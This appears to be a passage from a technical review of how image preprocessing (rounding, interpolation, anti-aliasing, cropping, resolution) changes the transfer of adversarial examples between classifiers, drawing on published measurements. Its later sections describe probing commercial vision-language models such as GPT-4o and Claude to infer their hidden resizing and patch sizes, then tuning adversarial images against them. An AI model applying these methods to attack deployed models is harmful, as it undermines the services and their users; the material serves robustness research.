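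These methods use only the surrogate, so they can guarantee that the saved image still fools the surrogate, but not that it fools the victim. Searching for the smallest sufficient λ may even reduce transfer, because it removes whatever part of the perturbation isn't needed to fool the surrogate.

A confidence margin suits transfer better. When Bu and colleagues raised κ, the Carlini-Wagner attack's setting for this margin, success after rounding rose from 10% to 99% with a perturbation about twice as long, and to 100% with one about three times as long. Carlini and Wagner had already proposed high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an undefended network to a defended one. But the margin doesn't help every attack. ZOO, which is modelled on Carlini-Wagner but estimates gradients from queries, found no adversarial images when Bu and colleagues required extra confidence.

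Finally, an attack can search among images with whole-number pixel values from the start, as Bu and colleagues' query attack, DFA, does. On Inception-v3 with a budget of 10, DFA succeeded on 99% of images when any wrong class would do and on 96% when aiming for a chosen class, with no loss in conversion. It needs the victim's class probabilities for every image it tries, so a transfer attacker who cannot query the victim cannot use it directly.

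### Rounding and the transfer rate

Most of these success rates are for the network on which the attack was optimized, so they do not measure how much rounding reduces transfer. On a victim with a different boundary, some minimal-norm images will succeed by a wide margin and others will narrowly fail. If the perturbation is much larger than a grey level, rounding should turn a few successes into failures and a few failures into successes, with little effect on the transfer rate. If most pixel changes are below half a grey level, rounding removes much of the perturbation, and the victim receives something close to the clean image.

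Bu and colleagues also measured transfer directly and found the same rates before and after rounding. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 as the victim and a budget of 10 grey levels. On 100 images, Carlini-Wagner fooled the victim 6% of the time and FGSM 38%. When the attacks aimed for a chosen class, the rates were 1% and 2%. On 200 MNIST images with another pair of networks, the two attacks transferred at 2.5% and 20%.

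Bu and colleagues set FGSM's steps to avoid the rounding problem, so the FGSM results are weak evidence about rounding. The Carlini-Wagner result is more informative but is based on six ImageNet images. If rounding undid one success in four, all six would still survive about 18% of the time. The experiment makes a very large loss unlikely but cannot rule out a moderate one.

Rounding is less of a concern for the fixed-budget attacks common in transfer benchmarks. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6 grey levels within a budget of 16. These settings can produce fractional values, because a pixel that moves up in some steps and down in others may end 3.2 or 6.4 grey levels from where it began. But every change is a multiple of 1.6, so if the original image has whole values, rounding never shifts a value by more than 0.4 grey levels. That is small next to the budget, and the attack does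 not stop at the decision boundary, so the pipeline loss from rounding should be close to zero.

Rounding can distort the comparison between surrogate and victim much more than it changes the victim's own success rate. Bu and colleagues tested Inception-v3 against a version of Carlini-Wagner that limits the largest pixel change. Counting any wrong class as a success, they found that rounding lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 68%. Suppose rounding caused the same drop on a ResNet-50 surrogate, and the saved files fooled the victim 6% of the time. A paper that tested the surrogate on floating-point arrays and the victim on saved files would report a gap of 94 points. Testing both on saved files would give a gap of 62 points, so rounding would account for 32 of the 94.

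## Resizing and interpolation

Rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a grey level. Resizing recomputes every value from neighbouring pixels, and it can ruin a perturbation even when the image size changes by a single pixel.

### How a resizer changes the perturbation

A resizer computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old pixels. The weights depend on the two image sizes and on the interpolation rule, but not on what the picture shows, so resizing is a linear map. If R stands for the map, x for the image and d for the perturbation, then

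R(x + d) = R(x) + R(d)

The victim receives the resized original plus the resized perturbation. Only rounding or clipping after the resize makes this inexact.

The weights for each new pixel add up to one, so a perturbation that brightens every pixel equally comes through unchanged. The opposite extreme is a checkerboard, which raises one pixel by ε and lowers each of its direct neighbours by ε. In plain bilinear interpolation, as Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, sets it out, a new pixel depends only on the four old pixels around the point where its centre falls. Let s and t be the horizontal and vertical distances from the first of those four to that point, measured in old pixels. The weights are then (1−s)(1−t), s(1−t), (1−s)t and st, and the checkerboard gives the four pixels the signs +, −, − and +. The new pixel receives

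ε[(1−s)(1−t) − s(1−t) − (1−s)t + st] = ε(1−2s)(1−2t)

A new pixel that lands exactly on an old one keeps the full change, and one that lands halfway between two keeps none of it. If the offsets are spread evenly, the horizontal and vertical factors each average one half in size, so a quarter of the amplitude survives on average. A budget of 8 grey levels then shrinks to an average change of 2. By contrast, a ripple that repeats every 32 pixels loses at most 0.5% of its amplitude. Real perturbations mix fine and coarse patterns, so their losses usually fall between these two cases.

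Even a tiny change of size produces the full range of offsets. When a resizer enlarges an image from 330 to 331 pixels, the first new pixel sits almost exactly on the first old one, and each later pixel falls another 1/331 of a pixel behind the old pixel with the same number, so the offset runs from 0 to 1 across the image. The checkerboard survives near the four corners, vanishes along the middle row and column, and keeps a quarter of its amplitude on average, the same fraction that would remain after doubling the image to 660 pixels.

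### Interpolation rules and anti-aliasing

The table compares five ways of computing a new pixel. The last two columns show how each method affects a checkerboard perturbation when shrinking an image to exactly half or one third of its width and height.

| Rule | How it computes a new pixel | Shrinking to a half | Shrinking to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | copies the closest old pixel | becomes a uniform shift of ε | full amplitude |
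| Bilinear | weighted average of the nearest 4 | vanishes | full amplitude |
| Bicubic | weighted sum of the nearest 16 | vanishes | full amplitude |
| Bilinear with anti-aliasing | weighted average over a window that widens as the image shrinks | vanishes | 1/81 |
| Area | plain average of the old pixels that the new one covers | vanishes | 1/9 |

When an image is shrunk to a third of its width and height, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly on the centre of an old one. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation without antialiasing then copy that old pixel and leave out the eight around it, as nearest-neighbour interpolation does.

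The uniform shift in the first row is an example of aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the smaller grid turns into a false coarse one. Anti-aliasing suppresses such patterns by averaging over more of the original pixels. When Lohn shrinks an image from 100 to 5 pixels without anti-aliasing, each new pixel is the average of four original ones. With anti-aliasing, pixels from a much wider area contribute, each with far less influence. Anti-aliasing has no effect when enlarging an image, according to TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* page.

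Unlike the other rules in the table, bicubic interpolation can also make a perturbation larger, because some of its weights are negative. A common version uses weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction for a point halfway between old pixels. If the perturbation's signs match those of the weights, a change of 8 grey levels grows to 12.5, well over the attacker's budget.

In a realistic case, an attacker works on 299-pixel images and the victim shrinks them to 224. Plain bilinear interpolation leaves about 25% of a checkerboard perturbation's amplitude on average, and the anti-aliased version leaves about 5%. Two victims with the same weights would therefore receive quite different perturbations if one used the plain version and the other the anti-aliased one, even if their libraries call both resizers bilinear.

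Anti-aliasing also affects transfer when the attacker perturbs a large photograph through the surrogate's own resizer. Plain bilinear interpolation from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels down to 299 by 299 reads only about 9% of the original pixels. The gradient is zero at the rest, so FGSM doesn't change them. A victim that shrinks the same file with anti-aliasing averages the changed pixels with the unchanged ones, which reduces a perturbation of 16 grey levels to about 1.4 at most. Lohn studies image-scaling attacks, which hide a second picture in the few pixels that such a bilinear resizer reads.

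### Current defaults

| Function | Default rule | Anti-aliasing when shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, `Image.resize` | bicubic | always |
| OpenCV, `cv2.resize` | bilinear | no |
| PyTorch, torchvision's `Resize` | bilinear | yes |
| TensorFlow, `tf.image.resize` | bilinear | only on request |

Pillow, the image library that many Python programs use to open and resize files, changed its default interpolation method from nearest-neighbor to bicubic in version 7.0.0, released in January 2020 (Pillow release notes, *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)*, 2020). An old script that doesn't specify an interpolation method can therefore produce different pixels on a newer installation. OpenCV's tutorial for `cv2.resize` shows bilinear interpolation, and TensorFlow lists bilinear with anti-aliasing off.

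Lohn surveyed libraries in 2020 and found that TensorFlow and OpenCV did not protect against aliasing by default, which the table shows is still true. He thought Pillow was harder to attack because it shrinks images in several steps. Pillow's *Concepts* page gives a different reason: its bilinear and bicubic filters use every input pixel that may contribute to the output value.

According to PyTorch's *Resize* page, the function always anti-aliased Pillow images in bilinear and bicubic modes, but before torchvision 0.17 it anti-aliased tensors, PyTorch's numerical arrays, only if the user asked. This could easily distort a transfer test, because clean photographs usually enter a program as Pillow images, while an attack produces tensors. With an older version, the same line of code could shrink the clean images with anti-aliasing and the adversarial ones without it.

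The same interpolation rule can give different results in different libraries. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, shrank a synthetic 6-by-6-pixel image to 3 by 3 using nearest-neighbour interpolation. Pillow produced an entirely black image and OpenCV an entirely white one.

### A resize of one pixel

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed random resizing and padding as a defence. One of their diagnostic experiments measured pipeline loss almost in isolation. They took 500 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly, resized them to 330 by 330 pixels, and attacked each network at that size. They then enlarged the adversarial images to 331 by 331 and tested them on the same network with the same weights.

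The extra pixel raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8% on Carlini-Wagner images, but only from 36.4% to 51.0% on FGSM images with a budget of 10 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each of the four networks before and after the resize, including the last network, which had trained on adversarial examples.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-v2-101 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Same, adversarially trained |
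|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 69.2 → 43.8 | 68.4 → 55.4 | 33.8 → 25.0 | 12.4 → 2.8 |
| FGSM, budget 5 | 68.8 → 51.2 | 74.4 → 64.2 | 38.6 → 29.8 | 8.8 → 3.4 |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 63.6 → 49.0 | 76.2 → 67.4 | 37.2 → 31.8 | 5.2 → 4.8 |
| DeepFool | 97.4 → 0.6 | 99.0 → 1.4 | 98.8 → 2.6 | 98.8 → 0.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.4 → 2.2 | 99.0 → 5.2 | 98.0 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 0.4 |

On Inception-v3, the pipeline loss is 95 points for Carlini-Wagner and 15 points for FGSM with a budget of 10. The few Carlini-Wagner images that Inception-v3 still misclassifies may be errors caused by the preprocessing rather than the attack, since random resizing and padding alone made it misclassify 2.7% of 5,000 clean images in a separate test.

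Xie and colleagues do not name the interpolation rule, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from blending pixels. Nearest-neighbor interpolation would repeat one row and one column and shift everything beyond them by one pixel, without blending any pixels. The network also processes a slightly larger array, which changes how its internal grid lines up with the image.

### A shift of one pixel

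A second experiment leaves the pixel values unchanged. Xie and colleagues placed the 330-pixel image in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, where it fits in four positions, and filled the remaining row and column with zeros. They optimized each perturbation over three of the positions, then tested the network on the perturbed image in the fourth. The fourth position differs from the others by a shift of one pixel down, right or both. The table again gives the percentage of images that fooled the network, starting with the average over the three positions used in optimization.

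| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-v2-101 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Same, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 63.6 → 60.4 | 70.2 → 65.6 | 28.7 → 26.0 | 11.8 → 5.2 |
| FGSM, budget 5 | 66.5 → 63.8 | 77.8 → 73.8 | 31.6 → 29.0 | 7.9 → 5.6 |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 78.7 → 76.4 | 32.6 → 29.6 | 6.3 → 6.0 |
| DeepFool | 99.1 → 2.8 | 99.1 → 4.8 | 99.1 → 12.4 | 98.5 → 0.8 |
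| Carlini-Wagner | 99.2 → 29.8 | 99.1 → 23.2 | 99.0 → 20.6 | 97.6 → 1.8 |

DeepFool fails almost as completely after a shift as after a resize, even though shifting leaves every value in its perturbation unchanged. FGSM loses less than 5 points on the three ordinary networks after a shift. Some of the difference between the shift and resizing results probably comes from the attacker's preparation rather than from interpolation, because the attacker prepared for three positions in the shift test but only one size in the resizing test.

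Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between the attacks to iterative attacks overfitting the network they were made on. That explanation doesn't fit the one-pixel tests very well, because the network's parameters never change in them. Their two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, are also their two minimal-norm attacks, and such attacks leave little or no margin beyond the decision boundary.

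Another of their tests favours the second explanation. They randomly changed the brightness of each adversarial image by up to 32 grey levels, which leaves the perturbation unchanged except where values are clipped. Inception-v3's accuracy on DeepFool images rose from 0% to 79.4%, but on FGSM images with a budget of 2 it rose only from 33.2% to 34.9%.

These results don't cover iterative FGSM, which takes multiple steps but uses its whole perturbation budget. Most transfer benchmarks use attacks of that kind, so neither the 95-point loss nor the 15-point loss applies to them directly. The nearest available figure comes from Li and colleagues' test of full preprocessing, in which iterative FGSM lost about an eighth of its successes. In the one-pixel resize test, FGSM with a budget of 10 lost nearly a quarter of its successes on Inception-v3.

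### Attackers who prepare for the resizer

The full defence resizes each 299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Xie and colleagues tested the defence against three attackers. The first did not know about the defence. The second knew the frame size and attacked the network with the image in the centre of the frame, without resizing. The third optimized each perturbation over 21 patterns: four sizes in five positions each, plus the full 331 pixels. The table shows the percentage of images that fooled the defended Inception-v3.

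| Attack | Unaware attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| FGSM, budget 5 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 66.0 |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepFool | 1.7 | 1.8 | 18.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.1 | 2.6 | 37.1 |

The first two columns come from 5,000 images and the third from 500, because attacking 21 patterns at once takes much more computation. Knowing the frame but not the position barely helped the attacker. Preparing for 21 patterns helped a great deal. With a budget of 10, FGSM again reached the 67% it had achieved on the undefended network. A large part of the pipeline loss therefore depends on whether the attacker expected the pipeline to change.

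In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence by optimizing over fresh random draws of the resizing and padding instead of a fixed set. Random resizing therefore doesn't reliably protect against an attacker who knows about it. The one-pixel measurements still hold, because they describe perturbations made for a single size. Transfer attacks also use random resizing and padding, under the name input diversity.

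The defence's result in a 2017 competition is closer to ordinary transfer, because the attacks came from other teams. Xie and colleagues combined their method with the adversarially trained network. Against 156 attacks on 5,000 images, the system classified 92.4% of the adversarial images correctly, compared with 77.3% for adversarial training alone. The competition version also flipped images at random and averaged its predictions over 30 patterns, so resizing and padding don't account for all of the 15-point difference.

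### What the choice of resizer does to clean images

Two benchmarks measure how much a network's accuracy changes when only the software around it changes. Wang, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-S, which contains ImageNet photographs processed with three decoders and six resizers. *SysNoise* (2023) extends this to four decoders, eleven resizers and more than 20 networks. Neither benchmark reports results on adversarial images, but both show how the victim's errors on ordinary images change with the pipeline.

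In *SysNoise*, replacing the resizer lowered ResNet-50's 76.4% accuracy by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. Replacing the decoder lowered it by 0.98 points. Larger networks in the same family generally lost less. MCUNet, a very small network for microcontrollers, lost 4 points on average and 9.3 at worst when only the resizer was replaced.

The decoder results depend heavily on which programs are compared. Wang, Li and colleagues found that OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg gave accuracies within 0.04 points of one another on each of their ordinary pre-trained networks, while DALI, a loading library from Nvidia, gave accuracies 0.7 to 2 points higher. They write that these networks were trained on images from Pillow. But *SysNoise* reports the same DALI accuracies for four MobileNetV2 networks and states that its models were trained with DALI. If the networks in both papers were trained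 with DALI, its higher accuracies may come from testing networks with the software used to train them.

The ImageNet-S paper shows this benefit directly in a retraining experiment, which *SysNoise* repeats with identical figures. Wang, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one resizer at a time and tested each version with all six. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of these versions and for one that used a randomly chosen resizer throughout training.

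| Trained with | Pillow nearest | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 72.2 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| Pillow nearest | 76.0 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| Random choice | 75.9 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear resizer performs almost as well with Pillow's bicubic one, but loses 2.5 points with OpenCV's bicubic. Anti-aliasing is the likely reason, because Pillow always applies it and OpenCV does not. With nearest-neighbor resizing in either library, the loss is about 4.5 points, and these errors would be counted as attack successes in a transfer rate that includes every wrong label.

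Anti-aliasing can also lower clean accuracy. Lohn used TensorFlow to shrink 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, once with the default setting and once with anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 86.9% to 85.0% and VGG16's from 71.3% to 69.0%. Lohn attributes the drop to blur, though a mismatch with the resizer used in training could have the same effect.

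The two benchmarks disagree about whether adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the resizer. Wang, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy gap of 5 points between Pillow's bilinear and nearest rules for an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap was 0.6 points for a version trained against perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, but that version's accuracy with the bilinear rule was 53.1%, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary network. *SysNoise* reports that adversarial training made ResNet-50 and a RegNetX network considerably more sensitive to both the resizer and the decoder. Wang, Li and colleagues used downloaded networks, whereas those in *SysNoise* were trained for the paper, so the training software may explain the disagreement.

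## Cropping, input resolution and unknown pipelines

Resizing changes a perturbation's pixels but keeps the whole image. Most ImageNet pipelines then crop the image, which removes its outer part and the perturbation there. The input resolution also matters because it determines how many pixels wide each object and each pattern in the perturbation is.

### What a crop removes

The standard pipeline, which enlarges a 224-pixel adversarial image to 256 pixels and crops it back to 224, keeps 77% of the perturbed area.

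More generally, suppose a pipeline resizes a square image from n to r pixels and keeps the central c. Then

surviving share of the area = (c/r)², and magnification = r/n.

The surviving share does not depend on the size of the attacker's image. The table applies the two formulas to common sizes.

| Attacker's image | Victim's pipeline | Perturbed area that survives | Magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
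| 224 | resize to 256, crop to 224 | 77% | 1.14 |
| 224 | resize to 232, crop to 224 | 93% | 1.04 |
| 224 | resize to 299 | 100% | 1.33 |
| 224 | resize to 384 | 100% | 1.71 |
| 299 | resize to 256, crop to 224 | 77% | 0.86 |
| 299 | resize to 224 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 384 | resize to 224 | 100% | 0.58 |
| 32 | resize to 224 | 100% | 7 |

Losing 23% of the area probably weakens a fixed-budget attack less than one would expect. If every pixel changes by the full budget, the L2 norm of the perturbation grows with the square root of the area, so the crop reduces the norm by only 12.5%. The crop also removes the edges, which usually give a classifier less information about the object than the centre does.

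An adversarial image that barely crosses the decision boundary can fail after a much smaller crop. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) describes an attacked 224-pixel photograph of a dog that the network classified as "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing one row of pixels lowered that confidence to 50.25%, and removing two columns as well changed the classification to golden retriever. This is a single image, and if the program stretched the cropped picture back to 224 pixels, interpolation may have weakened the attack as much as the missing pixels did.

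### Attacking before or after the crop

In most benchmarks, the attack perturbs the image after it has been cropped to the surrogate's 224-pixel input. A victim model that applies its full preprocessing pipeline therefore crops the image a second time.

An attacker can instead perturb the original photograph, by computing the gradient back through the surrogate's crop and resizer. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the standard crop covers a central square of about 328 by 328, or 57% of the picture. The gradient is zero outside that square, so FGSM leaves those pixels unchanged. If the victim uses the same pipeline, it crops away only unperturbed pixels, and the victim model's input is the same as the surrogate's apart from rounding and file compression.

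If the victim's crop is wider than the surrogate's, the victim sees an unperturbed margin. For example, a victim that resizes to 232 pixels instead of 256 sees more of the photograph, and the perturbed square fills only 82% of its view. An attack applied before the crop keeps its whole perturbation, but some of the pixels the victim sees may be unperturbed, while an attack applied after the crop covers everything the victim sees but can lose its outer part.

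The right version for a test depends on what the attacker submits. Someone who alters a full-size photograph and uploads it is attacking before the crop. Uploading a 224-pixel thumbnail is less common in practice, but many benchmark figures apply to that case.

### Networks that expect different sizes

A convolutional network's filters have a fixed width in pixels, so when the input size differs from the training size, each filter covers a different fraction of an object. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks at eight sizes from 64 to 768 pixels. For many of them, a size above the default improved clean accuracy, and brief fine-tuning at the new size improved it further. A victim model's errors on clean images therefore change with its input size.

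Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a unit. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches and a 384-pixel image gives 576. If a victim enlarges a 224-pixel adversarial image to 384 pixels, each of the surrogate's patches becomes about 27 pixels wide and no longer lines up with the victim's.

The direction of the size change also matters, because shrinking an image can remove fine patterns that enlarging it would only blur. An attack made on a 384-pixel network may therefore transfer worse to a 224-pixel network than the reverse, even if the two networks have learned very similar features.

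The contrast between enlarging and shrinking a perturbation is largest with 32-pixel images, such as those in the common photo dataset CIFAR-10. A perturbation at that size has only 3,072 values. When a victim model enlarges it to 224 pixels, each value spreads over a patch about 7 pixels wide, and the perturbation becomes a coarse pattern that further processing hardly affects. When a victim model instead shrinks an image by averaging each 7×7 block into one pixel, a checkerboard perturbation keeps only 1/49 of its amplitude.

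A benchmark can avoid the mismatch by using one image size for every network. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) resized 5,000 photographs to 299 pixels in advance and tested them on seven networks that all classified the original photographs correctly. The adversarial images then needed no resizing between surrogate and victim. This works well only if every network performs normally at the chosen size.

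### Eighteen models with different inputs

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured transfer in all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet models whose input sizes differed. The three MobileNets, for example, take 128, 160 and 224 pixels. When Su and colleagues resized the adversarial images to fit each victim, transfer fell significantly. They don't say by how much, but a large fall would fit the one-pixel resizing tests of Xie and colleagues.

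They therefore avoided interpolation. They centre-cropped the adversarial image if the victim took a smaller image than the surrogate, and added a white border if it took a larger one.

Both methods keep every remaining pixel exactly as the attacker set it, so fine patterns survive and objects keep their size in pixels. But the victim model receives an unusual picture. Cropping from 299 to 224 pixels removes 44% of the area, nearly twice as much as the standard crop, and leaves a close-up of the centre. A 224-pixel image padded to 299 pixels fills 56% of the frame, and the rest is white. A 128-pixel image would fill only 15% of the 331-pixel input that the large version of NASNet, another of the 18 models, normally takes.

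Networks trained on ordinary photographs may misclassify such pictures even without a perturbation. Su and colleagues count every wrong label from the victim as a success and do not report how often the victims fail on clean images with the same crop or border. They excluded photographs that the surrogate misclassified, but not those that the victim misclassified. They also ran an experiment on 327 photographs that all 18 models classified correctly, but from it they show only the size of perturbation each model needs, not transfer.

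This affects one of their main findings, that most adversarial images transfer well only within a family of models. Networks in the same family often share an input size and need no crop or border, but many pairs from different families need one or the other. The crop could lower the transfer rate between families by removing part of the perturbation, but either method could raise that rate by causing errors unrelated to the perturbation, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

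Their finding that images made on VGG networks transfer unusually well is less likely to be an artefact of preprocessing. VGG networks and DenseNets both normally take 224-pixel images, so each victim should have received images from both families with the same crop or border, and the VGG images still transferred better. The large perturbation budget may also have hidden some of the pipeline's effect. The main results for iterative FGSM use a budget of 0.3, apparently on the 0 to 1 scale, which is 76.5 grey levels. A perturbation that large can be weakened far more by preprocessing than one of 8 or 16 levels and still fool the victim.

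### Changing only the resolution

To measure the pipeline loss from resolution alone, an experimenter would vary only the size at which the adversarial images enter the network. Few published tests on image classifiers seem to do this.

The closest result comes from semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) attacked Deeplab v2, a network that can process an image at several scales. Perturbations made at 50% resolution transferred poorly to the network's other scales, and vice versa. The paper attributes this to convolutional networks not being scale-invariant, because their internal activations change considerably when an image is resized.

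This result combines two effects, because resampling changes the perturbation and the network responds differently at the new scale. Both effects also occur when the victim model has a different input size, so the result is relevant to classifiers, but it doesn't show how many points measured transfer would drop if the input size changed from 224 to 299 pixels.

Scale also affected transfer to other architectures, all trained at full resolution. Perturbations made at full resolution, or at several scales together, transferred to them best. Running a surrogate at the wrong size can therefore make its architecture seem worse for transfer than it is.

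### Victims behind a cloud service

In the cases so far, the experimenter could look up the victim's pipeline, but cannot do so with a commercial service. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. It used 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, cropped to 512 by 512 pixels because services built for high-resolution images may give meaningless answers to very small ones. AWS Rekognition, for example, labelled an image of a zero as text, a number and a symbol. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels.

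The table shows the share of images for which each service failed to return the true class. The first column is an average over all attacks on ResNet surrogates. The second is an estimate for the Carlini-Wagner attack on surrogates without pretraining, calculated from the coefficients of a regression that Mao and colleagues fitted to their results. For the last column, they shifted each pixel value up or down at random by the full budget, and tried up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate.

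| Service | All attacks | Carlini-Wagner (estimate) | Selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 19% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 15% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 2% | 25.4% |

A service's rate depends on its network, its pipeline and the rules for scoring its answers. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so it does not show that the networks behind AWS and Aliyun are more robust than the other two. In the slides for their talk, Mao and colleagues list "nontransparent" preprocessing among the differences between real services and laboratory models. They did not measure its effect, and could hardly have done so from outside, because a matched test needs direct access to the network and a service accepts only an image file.

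The noise results show that two services with identical networks could respond quite differently to the same file if their hidden resizers differ. When a service shrinks the 512-pixel image to 224 pixels, random noise of 25.5 grey levels keeps its full size under nearest-neighbour interpolation. Plain bilinear interpolation reduces it to a typical size of about 17 grey levels, and averaging over the covered area reduces it to about 11.

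The scoring adds further uncertainty. The services use their own labels and return several at once, so Mao and colleagues decided by hand which labels matched each ImageNet class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS and below 10% for Aliyun and Baidu. They warn readers against using the results to rank the services.

The estimates for Carlini-Wagner suggest that ordinary errors explain much of the gap. Even a mild change of pipeline can undo this attack, yet it still appears to score about 19% on Google. Much of that may be photographs that Google would have failed on under these rules even without the attack. However, Mao and colleagues describe the services' accuracies on clean images as similar, which counts against this explanation. The estimates are also rough, because the regression assumes that switching attacks changes the rate by the same number of points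 on every service.

### Inferring a hidden pipeline

An outsider may still be able to work out part of a hidden pipeline from a model's mistakes. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and return a text answer. Most of these models process images with a vision transformer. The method recovers the transformer's patch size and, if the pipeline resizes every image to one fixed size, that size too.

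The test image is a six-by-six grid of randomly coloured squares, and the model is asked to count the rows and columns. If the width of a square, when it reaches the transformer, is a whole multiple of the patch width, every patch falls inside a single square, so no patch contains an edge and the model often miscounts. Hu and colleagues varied the width of the squares and looked for regular dips in accuracy.

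If a model roughly preserves the size of the image it receives, the spacing between the dips equals its patch size. Claude 3.7 did badly when the squares were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, which implies 14-pixel patches. GPT-4.1-mini had dips at 32, 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies 16-pixel patches.

GPT-4o showed no regular dips. This is what one would expect from a pipeline that resizes every image to the same size S, because a six-by-six grid that fills the image then always has squares of width S/6, however large the file is. Hu and colleagues therefore placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas of width L. The resizer now scales the whole canvas by S/L, so squares of width D in the file reach the transformer with width D·S/L. With patches of width P, the dips come at

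D = k · P · L / S, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

and their spacing T gives the ratio S/P = L/T. On a 448-pixel canvas the dips were 14 pixels apart, so S/P is 32. The formula then predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the measurements agreed.

A ratio of 32 between input size and patch size fits 448-pixel inputs with 14-pixel patches, but also 512 with 16 and other pairs. To choose between them, Hu and colleagues sent each image once at an arbitrary size and once after resizing it themselves to each candidate size. The service doesn't need to resize an image that already has the right size, so the model's answer should change less often. In 320 cases, the 512-pixel version matched the original answer and the 448-pixel version did not, while the reverse happened in 109. The 512-pixel size also clearly beat 480 and 544, and the results for 448, 480 and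 544 did not differ significantly from one another.

| Model | Resizing | Patch size | Input size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | roughly keeps the image's size | 16 | varies |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | roughly keeps the image's size | 14 | varies |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | roughly keeps the image's size | 14 | varies |
| GPT-4.1-mini | roughly keeps the image's size | 16 | varies |
| InternVL 3.5 30B | fixed size | 14 | 448 |
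| GPT-4o | fixed size | 16 | 512 |

The Qwen and InternVL models are open, so anyone can check these results against their published settings. The evidence for the closed models is indirect. The method assumes that the pipeline does not crop, which an outsider can test by placing marks near the edges of an image and asking the model whether they are present. Even when it succeeds, the method does not reveal the interpolation rule, anti-aliasing or compression. A full run takes about 48,000 queries, but Hu and colleagues say a smaller one costing roughly $10 to $50 is enough to show the pattern.

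Given this result, a 299-pixel adversarial image would reach GPT-4o's transformer enlarged 1.71 times, with every pixel value recomputed, but would reach Claude's at about its original size. A transfer test that compares the two models on the same files therefore also measures the effect of their different resizing.

### How much knowing the pipeline helps

Hu and colleagues then used what they had inferred about the pipelines of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to attack both models. They used three vision transformers to perturb 1,000 images, with a budget of 8 grey levels. An attack succeeded if the victim's description matched a class the attacker had chosen. The ordinary attack used random crops and flips but no knowledge of either pipeline. The tuned versions passed the image through the intended victim's pipeline during the attack and penalized success through the other model's pipeline.

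| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Tuned for GPT-4o, against Claude | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Tuned for Claude, against GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

With 1,000 images, the gains on the intended victims, 8 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude, are unlikely to be due to chance. But the tuned attacks also include the penalty, and Hu and colleagues report no version without it, so the gains do not isolate the effect of knowing the pipeline. Because the penalty gives the attacker a second goal, pipeline knowledge alone might help more than these figures suggest.

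The recovered parts of the pipelines explain little of the 65-point gap between the two models under the ordinary attack. Claude's pipeline appears to resize less than GPT-4o's, so it should distort the perturbation less, yet the attack works far less often on Claude. Adapting the attack to Claude's pipeline raised its success rate on Claude to only 18.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the models themselves, from steps the method cannot detect, or from how closely the three surrogates resemble each victim.

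Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found a similar loss of transfer outside images. Attacks on Magika, Google's file-type classifier, transferred much less well to a version trained to read different bytes of each file. Attackers who could train many surrogates with varied byte ranges brought the success rate back above 90%.

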